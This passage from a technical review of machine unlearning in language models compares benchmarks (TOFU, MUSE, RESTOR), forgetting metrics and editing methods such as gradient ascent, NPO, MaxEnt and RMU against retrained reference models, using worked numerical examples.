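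TOFU gets around this by using questions and answers about invented authors. The pretrained model can't have read about them, so repeating the fine-tuning without the forget set produces a model that lacks those facts. But the forget set has at most about 150,000 tokens, roughly a nine-hundredth of the biology that Shilov and colleagues removed from Wikipedia. The model also learns it at the very end of training. Knowledge acquired this way may be easier to remove than knowledge that built up throughout training alongside everything else.

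*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses real text and models with 7 billion parameters. One of its forget sets contains 0.8 million tokens of BBC news. It divides the articles at random into sets to forget, retain and hold out for testing, so the forget set has no topic of its own. If the forget set contains an article about Scottish politics, the retain set may well contain another.

The other forget set is the Harry Potter books, and its retain set consists of pages from a Harry Potter fan encyclopaedia. The "retrained" model is therefore fine-tuned on text about the spells and characters, in addition to whatever it learned about them in pretraining. It is a reasonable reference for a publisher who wants the text of the books removed but doesn't mind if the model can still describe the plot. It can't show how a model would behave if it had never been trained on anything about Harry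 Potter.

The weaker design does have an advantage. A model with 7 billion parameters can answer questions and hold a conversation, so researchers can test it on tasks that a network trained on children's stories cannot do.

### What simple stories can stand for

Synthetic stories are useful for studying how removal works because researchers can often label the topic almost perfectly and then add a known amount of label error. The stories also contain entangled topics, such as trees and the birds that live in them. If an editing method can't remove trees without damaging the model's knowledge of birds, there is little reason to expect it to remove virology while preserving knowledge of vaccines.

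The keyword rule guarantees that a model retrained without trees never reads the word "tree", which makes up about 1% of the tokens in the forget set. Some of its forget loss therefore reflects a missing word rather than missing knowledge. This is even more true of Spanish, where many tokens never occur in the English stories. The stories also contain little botany to forget, since people in them mend trees with rope. A dangerous subject is more like a body of facts and procedures, much of it in ordinary words that also appear in harmless texts.

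Stories written by one or two language models in a small vocabulary are also more alike than text written by many people. A web page might explain how a disease spreads without using any medical term, or mention it in a footnote about something else. A classifier has to find such passages, and a keyword rule's success on TinyStories is little help in estimating how many the classifier would miss. The Wikipedia and FineWeb-Edu experiments give better evidence of this.

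The removed topics also make up an unrealistically large share of the training text. Shilov and colleagues think that even biology, at 4% of their text, probably takes up a larger share than a truly dangerous subject would in practice, and the story experiments remove between about 8% and 60%. With so much text on the topic, the original model learns it thoroughly, and the retrained model differs from it greatly. A rare subject might leave a much smaller difference, which would be harder to measure in a small model.

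Some tests are too hard for small models, whatever text the models are trained on. Shilov and colleagues judged their models too small for meaningful results on WMDP, a set of questions about knowledge relevant to weapons, so they relied on loss instead. Rathi and Radford tried medical exam questions on their smaller models, but even the unfiltered ones did so badly that the scores couldn't show whether filtering had worked. Only their models with 1.8 billion parameters scored well enough for the exam to be useful.

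## How forgetting is measured against a retrained model

The simplest measure of forgetting is the forget loss. The target is the retrained model's loss, but an edit can easily overshoot it. A model that gives each of 50,257 tokens the same probability has a loss of ln(50,257), or about 10.8, on any text. An edit can push the loss even higher by giving the correct token a probability below 1 in 50,257.

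Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, asked several versions of Llama 3.1 8B what the father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa, an invented author in the TOFU benchmark, does for a living. The retrained model, which they had not fine-tuned on her, gave "a professional videographer" a probability of about 30% and "a respected dermatologist in Taipei" about 15%. A dietitian, a podiatrist and an accountant got smaller shares. They trained another copy by gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set. Its total loss on the videographer sentence was 1,856, against 1.2 for the retrained model. Uniform guessing would give about 235 for a sentence of 20 tokens. The gradient ascent model answered the question by repeating the word "narratives".

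Overshooting is a problem even for a developer who only cares about removing the topic, because anyone who tests the model on many topics can identify the removed one by finding where the model breaks down.

A model can match the retrained model's forget loss by getting worse at everything. To account for this, Shilov and colleagues record the forget and retain losses at regular intervals during training and compare models at points where their retain losses are equal.

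### The compute ratio

A difference in loss is hard to interpret because each further reduction takes more training than the last. Roland and colleagues therefore convert losses into amounts of training. To calculate their compute ratio, they take the number of steps after which the original model had the same loss as the model under test, and divide it by the number of steps the original model took to reach its final loss. A ratio of 1 means that the model under test has lost no knowledge.

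As an invented example, suppose the original model's loss on some topic after s steps is 1 + 3s^(−0.1), and it trains for 10,000 steps, ending at a loss of about 2.19. A retrained model has a loss of 2.25 on the same text. The original reached 2.25 after about 6,340 steps, so the compute ratio is about 0.63. The final losses differ by less than 3%, but it took more than a third of the original's training for its loss to fall from 2.25 to 2.19. Early in training, the loss fell by about as much in the 25 steps between steps 75 and 100.

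In practice, Roland and colleagues measure the original model's loss about 100 times during training, separately for each topic, and fit the curve

L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α).

They then solve it for s to turn any loss into a number of steps. Unlike the invented curve, the fitted curve has no constant term, so it eventually falls below any positive loss. It can therefore give a finite number of steps, and a ratio above 1, for a model that does better than the original. On a curve with a floor of 1, no number of steps would correspond to a loss of 0.9.

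Roland and colleagues describe the ideal compute ratio on a removed topic as zero, but their retrained models have ratios well above that. A model retrained on SimpleStories without the deadline category had a ratio of 0.65 on deadline stories, which are mostly ordinary English. An edited model with a ratio of 0.1 would have lost far more than retraining removes.

Shilov and colleagues do a similar conversion with a different curve. They train four original models, with 34 million to 254 million parameters, to completion and fit a curve to their final losses and total computation. The 254-million-parameter model retrained without biology articles had a biology loss that training on unfiltered data would reach with 95% less computation, a ratio of 0.05.

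The two conversions can give different results because developers usually lower the learning rate (the size of the updates) towards the end of a run, which reduces the loss. A model halfway through a long run therefore tends to have a higher loss than one that has finished a run half as long. Reading the steps off a single run, as Roland and colleagues do, may make the ratio somewhat too high. Using only completed runs avoids this, but requires training several models of different sizes.

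### Loss on a few words

A few tokens can also be enough to raise the average loss. This is a particular risk when researchers delete part of a network after training, because the remaining part may give some tokens extremely low probabilities.

Suppose a deletion makes the Spanish word "árbol" (tree) a thousand times less likely everywhere and changes nothing else. The loss on each occurrence rises by ln(1,000), or about 6.9. If the word makes up 1% of the text, the average loss rises by 0.069. In the invented example above, that would cut the compute ratio from 1 to 0.57. But the model has barely forgotten anything, because it still gives "árbol" a higher probability in the right places than in the wrong ones. Someone could undo the damage by making the word a thousand times more likely.

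Shilov and colleagues do this with logit-bias calibration. A logit is the score a language model computes for each token before turning the scores into probabilities. After training, they add an adjustable number to each token's logit (50,257 numbers in total) and leave the rest of the model unchanged. They train these numbers to minimise the forget loss plus 100 times the retain loss, so the adjustment can't improve predictions about the topic by making other predictions much worse. Then they measure the losses again.

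The added numbers are the same in every context, so they can correct how often the model predicts "árbol" overall, but they can't add knowledge of which sentences the word belongs in. Calibration also helps when a retrained model never saw a word such as "tree" in training, because it raises how often the model predicts the word to roughly the word's usual frequency. A larger share of the remaining forget loss is then due to missing knowledge.

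Calibration gives the retrained model a little information about the topic, because Shilov and colleagues calibrate on both the forget and the retain set, even when the model's training included nothing from the forget set. Calibration also can't detect an edit that suppresses a word only in certain contexts. The researchers skip calibration when comparing models of different sizes, to avoid having more settings to choose.

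Shilov and colleagues also check the loss on individual tokens by plotting the distribution of calibrated losses over all tokens in their biology test set. The model with its biology parameters deleted had more tokens with moderately high losses than the retrained models did, but no long tail of extreme losses. They conclude that the deletion removed biology broadly and didn't just damage the model's predictions of a few words.

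Roland and colleagues instead examine single sentences. In one about the herpes virus HSV-1, a model retrained without virology had a much higher loss than the original on words such as "latency" and "viral", and almost the same loss on the grammatical words. They found similar patterns in sentences about cybersecurity and nuclear physics, but they chose all three sentences to illustrate the effect.

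One team counts a broad rise in loss as a good sign, while the other counts a rise concentrated on a few specialised terms. These criteria are compatible, since a biology article contains many such terms, but they show how easily one could call almost any pattern a success. The pattern of loss should resemble the retrained model's, whatever that is.

### Forget quality in TOFU

Many benchmarks test answers to questions instead of loss on running text. *TOFU* (2024) compares the edited and retrained models through a truth ratio, which it calculates for each question about an invented author:

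truth ratio = (average probability of several wrong answers) / (probability of a paraphrase of the right answer).

Each answer's probability is the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so that long answers aren't at a disadvantage. If the wrong answers average 0.1 and the right one gets 0.5, the ratio is 0.2. A model that gives right and wrong answers similar probabilities has a ratio near 1.

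A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the two models' truth ratios over the whole forget set. For any value x, each model has some share of questions with a truth ratio below x, and D is the largest difference between the two shares at any x. Forget quality is the test's p-value, which is the probability of getting a D at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. It is often given as the base-10 logarithm of the p-value instead. When *TOFU* compared models that had never trained on the forget data, the p-values were between 0.77 and 0.99, as they should be.

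The p-value also depends on the number of questions. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) approximates it as 2·exp(−nD²) for n questions. TOFU has 4,000 questions, so removing 1% of it means n = 40 and removing 10% means n = 400. With D = 0.2, the p-value is about 0.4 for n = 40 and about 0.0000002 for n = 400. The edited model therefore scores very well on the small forget set and very badly on the large one, even though it differs from the retrained model by the same amount in both cases. The test also ignores which question each ratio came from, so an edited model could match the retrained model's distribution of ratios while containing information about quite different authors.

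Cho and colleagues found a more basic failure. After they applied gradient ascent to 1% of TOFU, forget quality improved from −20.73 to −5.03 on the logarithmic scale, yet the model could still recite the answers, including that one author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. Gradient ascent had made the paraphrased answers less likely but not the original wording, and forget quality was far worse when they calculated it with the originals. A score of −5.03 is a p-value of about 0.00001, so the test still rejects the hypothesis that the unlearned and retrained models behave alike, but an improved score does not always mean that the model has forgotten more.

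A measure called FADE doesn't depend on prepared answers. For each question, it samples 100 answers from the retrained model and calculates how much more likely they are under the retrained model than under the edited one. It then does the reverse with answers from the edited model and adds the two average log-ratios. Identical models would score zero. None of the five editing methods tested produced a score close to the one between two retrained models, and gradient ascent left the model further from the retrained one than it had been before the edit.

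FADE is closer to the formal definition of unlearning than forget quality is, but it measures any difference from the retrained model, not just remaining knowledge. A model that answers "narratives narratives" has a very high score because the retrained model would almost never produce this, and so does a model that declines to answer. For someone who wants to remove weapons knowledge, either may be better than the original model, even if its score is worse.

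### Privacy leakage in MUSE

The MUSE benchmark by Lee and colleagues tests whether someone could tell from the edited model that the forget set had been in its training data. Models usually have a lower loss on documents they trained on. For each BBC article, Lee and colleagues calculate a score from the tokens with the lowest probabilities. They then compare the forget set with similar articles that no model trained on. Their AUC is in effect the chance that a random forget article is harder to predict, by this score, than a random held-out one. It was close to 0 for the original model and 0.47 for the retrained one. The benchmark defines

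privacy leakage = (AUC of edited model − AUC of retrained model) / (AUC of retrained model).

A large negative value means that the model still predicts the forgotten articles suspiciously well, and a large positive value means that it predicts them suspiciously badly. Either shows that the articles were in the training data.

MUSE also has the model continue passages from the articles and answer questions about them. It scores the results with ROUGE, which measures how many words the model's text shares, in the same order, with the correct one. These are some of the scores for news:

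| Model | Continuing forgotten articles | Questions on forgotten articles | Privacy leakage | Questions on retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8% | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0% | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 5.2% | 0 |
| Gradient ascent, with ordinary training on the retain set | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1% | 27.3 |

The retrained model scores 33.1 on questions about articles it never read, because plausible guesses share words with the right answers. A score of zero is therefore a sign of damage. For the privacy test, Lee and colleagues accept leakage values within 5% of zero. Gradient ascent alone almost passes, but only because it has ruined the model for all text alike. In the last row, the score on forgotten articles almost matches the retrained model's. However, the privacy leakage shows that nearly every forgotten article is now harder to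 predict than articles the model never trained on, and the model has lost half its score on retained articles.

The privacy test was designed to check whether documents have been deleted, and it is less useful for topics. An edited model might lose all trace of the oak stories in its training data but still predict new stories about oaks well. It would pass the test because its losses on the old and new stories would be similar.

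### Recovered knowledge and related text

Both benchmarks give a model a higher score when it stops giving certain answers. Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024), in *RESTOR*, also test whether unlearning restores the answers the model would have given without the forget set. They trained Llama 3 8B further on 3,000 passages with false claims about 50 famous people, for example that Nelson Mandela was born in the United States. In one version of the experiment, this lowered the model's accuracy on 1,051 facts about these people from 66% to 46%. They then tried to make the model unlearn the passages, without giving the editing methods any of the correct facts.

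Negative preference optimisation, a gentler relative of gradient ascent, brought accuracy back to 63%. Gradient ascent reduced it further, to 35%. Rezaei and colleagues looked at the facts that the false passages had made the model get wrong:

| After the edit, the model gives | Negative preference optimisation | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer again | 73% | 21% |
| A different wrong answer | 20% | 66% |
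| The same false answer | 6% | 12% |

The methods would score 94% and 88% on a test that only checked whether the false answer was gone. These scores would not reflect most of the difference between the methods.

However, the false passages came last in training and changed only a small set of added weights, so the correct facts were probably still in the network. Rezaei and colleagues also corrupted the model more thoroughly, by replacing common names in encyclopaedia passages with those of five of the famous people. Accuracy dropped from 67% to 31%, and stayed between 28% and 32% after the edits, whichever method was used. For a topic that appeared throughout training, there may be no earlier state to return to, and only a retrained model can show what the edited one should output instead.

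A forget set is also only a sample of the knowledge someone wants to remove. In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) test edited models on text related to the forget set but not in it. To produce this text, they briefly fine-tune a model on the forget set, generate sentences that this training has made more likely, and alter those sentences to make them less similar to the forget set. If the forget set is a fantasy novel, the result should resemble fan fiction.

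The comparison covered three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, three forget sets (a novel, toxic comments and text relevant to biological weapons), two editing methods and seven common measures of forgetting. In 61.1% of cases, the average score on the new sentences differed from that on the forget set by more than half a standard deviation. The new sentences mostly appeared less forgotten.

This is good evidence that measures based only on the forget set overstate how far forgetting extends. It's weaker evidence that the edits failed, because Jia and colleagues didn't compare the edited models with retrained ones, which they considered too expensive. A model never trained on the novel might also predict fan fiction about wizards quite well after training on other fantasy stories. With small models, one could check this by testing the retrained model on the generated sentences too. The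 small experiments avoid part of the problem, since they measure forget loss on stories or articles kept out of training. But these texts come from the same source as the forget set and were selected by the same keyword rule or classifier, so they don't test whether the model can still use the knowledge in other kinds of text.

### Which measures agree

Researchers have started to test the measures themselves, for example by applying them to models whose training data is known. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) tests 20 measures this way, following a 2025 framework by Dorna and colleagues. It uses 30 models that were trained on the forget set and 30 that weren't. A measure is faithful if it separates the two groups. It is robust if its result for an edited model still holds after someone compresses the model's weights or trains it briefly on the removed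 material.

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) cites Dorna and colleagues' finding that no single measure of forgetting is both faithful and robust, so it reports several, including forget quality and privacy leakage. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) compared 13 measures on a 7-billion-parameter model that handles images and text. Word overlap with the correct answer did well, while Min-K%++, a test for whether a text was in the training data, had the lowest overall score. The paper notes that word overlap could do worse when a model gives the right answer in other words.

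Agreement between measures can also mislead. In *UnlearningSoup*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited a 1-billion-parameter model many times with different settings. Mostly the same edited models scored well on ROUGE and on extraction strength, which reflects how much of an answer one must supply before the model completes the rest word for word. Extraction strength also closely tracked an overall quality score, partly because it is one of the score's components. The loss that the editing method optimised was a poor guide to test performance, which rose and then fell while the loss kept improving.

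To combine forgetting and retention, Yang and colleagues use the formula

100·√(forget score² + (1 − retain score)²),

where lower is better. It treats zero as the ideal forget score. If one puts in the scores for news questions from MUSE, the retrained model gets 56. A model with the same retain score that never produced a single correct word about the forgotten articles would get 45, and so would appear better than the model it is supposed to imitate. Two measures with this flaw can agree perfectly and still pick the wrong edit.

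### Neighbouring topics and random seeds

Retained performance needs the same care, since the damage is likely to be greatest on topics close to the removed one. These are the changes for Shilov and colleagues' two retrained Wikipedia models, which trained on extra text in place of the removed articles, converted into computation:

| Test articles | Without biology | Also without medicine, chemistry and environment |
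|---|---|---|
| General topics | 10% gain | 15% gain |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% loss | 67% loss |

Averaging the two figures for the first model would suggest a small gain.

The 7% loss suggests that properly removing biology should also make an edited model worse at predicting medical articles, since learning biology helps with them. An edited model that does worse on medicine than the retrained one has collateral damage, while one that does clearly better may have kept some biology, unless it trained on more medical text.

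The random seed affects a retrained model's answers as well as its weights. Cho and colleagues trained three models with different seeds, which gave probabilities of about 3%, 0.07% and 0.003% to the answer that Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father is a dietitian. It would be pointless to make an edited model match any one of them on this answer. But the three models agreed on the general range of likely professions, which is why Cho and colleagues use the distance between retrained models as the realistic target for an edited one.

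Compute ratios are also sensitive to seeds. In the invented example, if the original model's final loss were 0.01 higher by chance, it would count as having trained for about 9,200 steps instead of 10,000, which would raise every other model's ratio by about 9%. Roland and colleagues train three models for each setting and report 90% confidence intervals, but they treat the original model's average as fixed, so the intervals leave out its variation between seeds. A difference of a few hundredths between the ratios of an edited and a retrained model could therefore be due to chance even if their intervals don't overlap.

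## Methods that edit an already trained model

Most post-hoc unlearning methods are short training runs that start from the original model and use a different loss. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, write the general objective as

forget term + γ · retain term.

Training adjusts the weights to minimize this sum. The forget term falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, the retain term falls as the model gets better on the retain set, and γ sets the balance between them. The methods differ mainly in their forget term. None of the five standard methods described here uses a retrained model in its objective, so the objective doesn't make the edit stop at the model that retraining would have produced.

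### Gradient ascent and gradient difference

Gradient ascent has no retain term. It computes the gradient on a batch from the forget set, as in ordinary training, but moves every weight in the opposite direction to raise the forget loss. This is meant to roughly undo the training that lowered the loss. The reversal isn't exact, because the original model learned about the topic over thousands of updates mixed with updates about everything else, whereas gradient ascent starts from the finished weights and uses only the forget set.

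Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, as an example with a three-word vocabulary shows. Suppose the words are "oak", "bird" and "car", and the forget set contains the phrase "there was a big oak". After "there was a big", the original model gives "oak" a probability of 0.8 and the other two words 0.1 each, while a retrained model would give "oak" 0.2.

The model computes these probabilities from a score for each word. If p is the probability of "oak", one step of ordinary training with a step size of 1 raises the score for "oak" by 1 − p. These steps shrink as p approaches 1, so training stabilises by itself. Gradient ascent instead lowers the score by 1 − p, so its steps grow as p falls. The first step is 0.2, the step is 0.8 when p reaches 0.2, and the steps stay close to 1 as p approaches zero. The table shows the results of applying the steps directly to the three scores, and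 the results for negative preference optimisation (NPO), a gentler method explained below.

| Steps | Probability of "oak", gradient ascent | Loss, gradient ascent | Probability of "oak", NPO | Loss, NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 1.6 | 0.30 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.0002 | 8.4 | 0.06 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 0.00000000007 | 23.4 | 0.02 | 4.0 |

After five steps, gradient ascent has reached the retrained model's probability. The sixth step is larger than any before it, and from about the tenth step on, the loss rises by 1.5 with every step, without limit. In a real network, the weights that produce "oak" also help to produce other words, so changing them damages the model's predictions of those words too.

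In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) do a similar calculation for a simple classifier and call the result catastrophic collapse. When they applied gradient ascent to TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, performance on retained questions soon dropped to zero. Forget quality improved briefly, then fell too.

Stopping early would help, but a developer without a retrained model doesn't know when to stop. No single loss is right for the whole forget set, either. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, measured the likelihood a retrained model assigned to the answers in TOFU's forget set, and the values varied widely. Some answers are easier than others to guess from the remaining data, so an edit that stops at the right average loss can still leave the wrong loss on most individual answers.

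Gradient difference adds a retain term, which is the ordinary loss on the retain set. It minimises

−(forget loss) + (retain loss).

The retain term repairs some of the damage as it occurs, but it doesn't limit how far the forget loss can rise. Suppose a retain story contains "there was a big bird". The objective for this opening is then ln p(oak) − ln p(bird), which equals the score of "oak" minus the score of "bird". Every step lowers the first score by 1 and raises the second by 1, without limit. The probability of "car" also falls towards zero, even though cars are not a topic to be forgotten, because the retain set has no example of "car" after those words. A retain set of realistic size has fewer such gaps, but it is still only a sample of what the developer wants to keep.

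### Negative preference optimisation

NPO keeps the direction of gradient ascent but makes the steps smaller as the model forgets. Zhang and colleagues derived it from direct preference optimisation, a method that trains chatbots on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. NPO treats the forget text as the rejected answer and leaves out the preferred one. Its forget term is the average over the forget set of

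(2/β) · ln(1 + (p/p₀)^β),

where p is the probability that the edited model gives the text, p₀ is the probability that the original model gave it, and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. The resulting gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by

2(p/p₀)^β / (1 + (p/p₀)^β).

At the start p equals p₀, so this factor is 1 and the two methods take the same first step. With β = 1, the factor is 0.4 when the probability of "oak" has fallen from 0.8 to 0.2, and about 0.05 when it reaches 0.02. In the table, NPO also pushes the probability below the retrained model's, between the fifth and sixth steps, but its loss after 20 steps is 4.0, compared with 23.4 for gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that NPO approaches collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. On TOFU, they report that versions of NPO were the first methods to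 get reasonable results when removing half or more of the authors, while earlier methods had difficulty removing a tenth.

NPO therefore gives the developer more time to stop training, but it doesn't show when to stop. Its loss can't fall below zero, and it approaches zero only as the probability of the forget text does.

The benefit also depends on β. Zhang and colleagues show that NPO turns into gradient ascent as β approaches zero. In the MUSE benchmark, Lee and colleagues used β = 0.1. When a text's probability has dropped to a thousandth of its original level, NPO still multiplies its gradient by 0.67 at that setting, compared with 0.002 at β = 1. That may be why NPO without a retain term did as badly as gradient ascent on their news articles. They checked each model after every pass over the forget set and stopped training once its score on retained articles fell below the retrained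 model's. Both methods had already reached zero by that check, so the collapse happened within a single pass. Their stopping rule also requires a retrained model, which developers wouldn't have if they were editing to avoid retraining.

### Entropy maximisation and representation misdirection

Entropy maximisation (MaxEnt) has a stopping point. Its forget term measures the distance between the model's next-token probabilities and a uniform distribution, in which every token is equally likely. Its retain term is the ordinary loss on the retain set. With a vocabulary of three words, for example, the forget term reaches its minimum when each word has a probability of one third, and its updates then stop.

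However, a model trained without any text about trees still predicts "the" and "and" in the usual places, so MaxEnt would remove much more than knowledge of trees if it fully reached its uniform target. The retain term probably limits this, since it trains the same model to predict the same common words in similar sentences.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the model's internal calculations instead of its predictions. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark*, along with the test questions on weapons-related knowledge. A transformer processes text in layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. RMU works as follows:

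1. Choose a layer, draw a random list of numbers u of the same length as its activations, and multiply it by a constant c.
2. For text x from the forget set, train the model to bring its activations h(x) close to c·u, by minimising the squared distance ‖h(x) − c·u‖².
3. For text from the retain set, train it to keep its activations close to the original model's h₀(x), by minimising ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖².

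When the model processes text about the topic, its later layers receive activations unrelated to that text and can't make sensible predictions. As with MaxEnt, the forget term has a minimum, but the random target is unrelated to what a retrained model would compute.

RMU needs little computation because it updates only a small part of the network. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) identifies RMU's weakness as a lack of selectivity. RMU pushes all the activations for forget text towards the random target, including those the model also uses for retained text. If a story about an oak and a story about a bird have similar activations, steps 2 and 3 conflict.

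### How edited models compare with retrained ones

In the experiment with a 28-million-parameter model and children's stories, Cloud and colleagues compared RMU with retraining on the filtered stories. When every story about trees was labelled, RMU produced the highest forget loss of all the methods, including retraining. Cloud and colleagues count a larger increase in forget loss as better unlearning, but RMU overshot if the aim is to imitate a model that never read about trees. Most of the increase disappeared when they trained the edited model on a few forget stories.

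RMU ranked first only when all the forget stories were labelled. When unlabelled forget stories counted as retain stories, RMU's retain term trained the model to keep its original activations on stories about trees, which worked against the forget term.

In the arithmetic experiment, Lee and colleagues tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. They tried many settings for each method and chose those with the best balance between the two:

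| Method | Accuracy on addition and subtraction | Accuracy on multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| MaxEnt | 80% | 1.3% |
| RMU | 62% | 6.8% |

MaxEnt did better than RMU on both counts. A model that never practised multiplication should get few such problems right, and accuracy can't go below zero, so an edited model can't score much lower than that on this test. The important difference is the gap of 18 percentage points in addition and subtraction, which must come from the editing because both edits started from the same original model. One possible reason is that word problems about addition and multiplication are represented similarly inside the network, so RMU can't scramble one without disturbing the other.

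This doesn't contradict the result for the stories, because Cloud and colleagues didn't test MaxEnt, and they measured loss rather than accuracy. But it does mean that a single task isn't enough to rank the methods.

Studies of larger models find overshoot and its opposite. Lu and colleagues edited Llama 2 7B after fine-tuning it on TOFU, and separately after fine-tuning it on 8,000 abstracts of scientific papers from 20 subject categories. They removed a tenth of TOFU in the first case and one category of abstracts in the second. Their "retrained" models repeat only the fine-tuning. The scores show how much of the correct text the model reproduced, on a scale from 0 to 1:

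| Model | Forgotten authors | Retained authors | Forgotten abstracts | Retained abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Retrained | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.17 | 0.91 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Gradient difference | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| NPO | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.64 |

NPO removed too much about the authors and far too little of the abstracts. Gradient ascent made the model poor at completing any abstract, which is the only reason its score on the forgotten abstracts looks almost perfect. Gradient difference came close to the retrained model on both forget sets, but it lowered the score on retained authors by a third and on retained abstracts by half. It was also unreliable, since with another model, Qwen3-8B, its score on forgotten authors averaged 0.28 over three runs, with a spread of ±0.19.

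An edited model can score well below a retrained model on one test of forgetting and well above it on another. MUSE combined NPO with ordinary training on the retained news articles. The resulting model scored 1.2 when asked to continue articles it was meant to forget, against 20.8 for the retrained model, but it scored 54.6 on questions about the same articles, against 33.1 for the retrained model. The edit had suppressed the articles' wording far more than retraining would have, but left much of their content in the model.

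Lu and colleagues argue that the problem is treating unlikely text as the goal. In one example, the original model correctly names "Nell: A Tale of Emerald Isle" as the book most influenced by an invented author's father, a radiologist. The retrained model makes up a title, "The X-Ray of Shadows", and a collapsed model repeats the word "keen". An objective that only penalises likely text scores "keen keen keen" above the plausible made-up title, because the original model would have been less likely to write the repetition.

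Their alternative first trains a classifier to guess which contributor's data an answer came from. It then uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model based on scores for its answers, to make the answers harder to trace to the forgotten contributors. With Llama 2 7B, this method scored 0.41 on forgotten authors and 0.80 on retained ones. These results are closer to the retrained model's than those of the methods in the table, but the score on retained authors is still well below 0.92.

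Overshoot is sometimes deliberate. Lu and colleagues also trained a model to answer "I don't know" to questions about the forgotten authors. This lowered its score on those authors to 0.03, while its score on the retained authors was 0.80. They object that such refusals reveal whose data the developer removed, which matters more for privacy requests than for weapons knowledge.

### Damage to retained topics

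Collateral damage is usually worst on text similar to the forget set. Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured this in *PreUnlearn* with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subject areas, made 100 forget sets of 50 passages each, edited the models separately for each set, and compared perplexity before and after each edit. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so it doubles when the loss rises by 0.69.

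After gradient ascent on Llama, perplexity rose on average to 5.2 times its original value on the forget set, 3.8 times on other passages from the same subject area, and 2.4 times on the other nine areas. Leaving 50 passages out of the enormous training set of an 8-billion-parameter model would hardly change its predictions on unrelated subjects, so nearly all of the increase on the other nine areas must be damage from the edit.

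Su and colleagues also gave this model multiple-choice questions based on the passages. Accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on the forget set, 3.6 on the same subject area and 2.9 on the others. These drops are much smaller than we would expect from the perplexities, and the model still answered 52% of the questions on the forget set correctly.

NPO did much less damage, but it also caused much less forgetting. NPO and UNDIAL, another editing method, raised perplexity on the forget set to only 1.05 to 1.65 times the original value. Damage can only be compared fairly at the same degree of forgetting, so Su and colleagues divide the logarithm of the perplexity ratio on other text by the logarithm of the ratio on the forget set. For gradient ascent on Llama, the averages give a result of about 0.54 for unrelated subjects, which means that loss on those subjects rose roughly half as much as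 on the forget set.

The damage also varied between forget sets, even with the same method and settings. Su and colleagues could partly predict it from the texts alone, for example from how similar the forget set was to the passages they wanted to keep. For gradient ascent on Llama, their best statistical model explained about 70% of the variation in a subject area they had held out entirely. A developer could use such predictions to compare possible forget sets before editing the model.

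The most extreme examples of entanglement come from images. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, trained a classifier to sort photographs into 20 broad groups and then tried to make it forget aquarium fish, one of five kinds of fish in the "fish" group. With an editing method called DELETE, accuracy on new photographs changed as follows:

| Photographs | Original | After DELETE |
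|---|---|---|
| Aquarium fish | 90% | 0.7% |
| The four other kinds of fish | 80% | 2.8% |
| The other 95 kinds of object | 85% | 82% |

Average accuracy over all 99 retained kinds fell only from about 85% to 79%, even though the classifier could now recognise hardly any fish.

Cheng and colleagues avoid most of this damage by editing the model in two steps. They first raise the loss on aquarium fish while holding the loss on unrelated photographs steady. Then they retrain on the other fish, removing from each update the part that would change the loss on aquarium fish or on unrelated photographs. At first, the model relearned some of the forgotten photographs during retraining. Their loss fell to nearly zero while the loss on other aquarium fish photographs rose, so the average stayed the same. After they added a penalty for changes in the whole distribution of losses, accuracy was 2% on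 aquarium fish and 78% on other fish.

However, 2% is too low if the goal is to match retraining. A classifier that had never trained on aquarium fish would probably still recognise many of them as fish from what it learned about the other four kinds. Cheng and colleagues state that they aim for the lowest possible accuracy rather than to match retraining, which makes entanglement look worse than it would if they aimed for a match.

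The paper's only experiment with text uses RoBERTa, a language model, to label sentences as toxic or normal. The researchers first trained it with wrong labels, so that it treated toxic sentences about LGBTQ people as normal, and then tried to make it forget those labels. Gradient ascent reduced the share of these toxic sentences that it labelled normal from 78% to 44%. But accuracy fell from 95% to 67% on harmless sentences about LGBTQ people, and from 86% to 76% on all other sentences. This resembles the results with photographs, although a model that chooses between two labels differs greatly from one that writes text.

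Newer methods reportedly strike a better balance between removing a topic and preserving the model's other abilities. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) proposes an edit after which Llama 3 8B and Yi 34B scored lower on the WMDP questions than they did after RMU, and slightly higher on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. This is evidence that some of RMU's damage is avoidable. But the comparison treats lower accuracy on WMDP as better, so it can't detect overshoot.

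### The case for editing

The strongest practical argument for editing is that it needs very little labelled text. In Lee and colleagues' language experiment, fewer than 200,000 labelled tokens were enough to suppress Korean almost completely.

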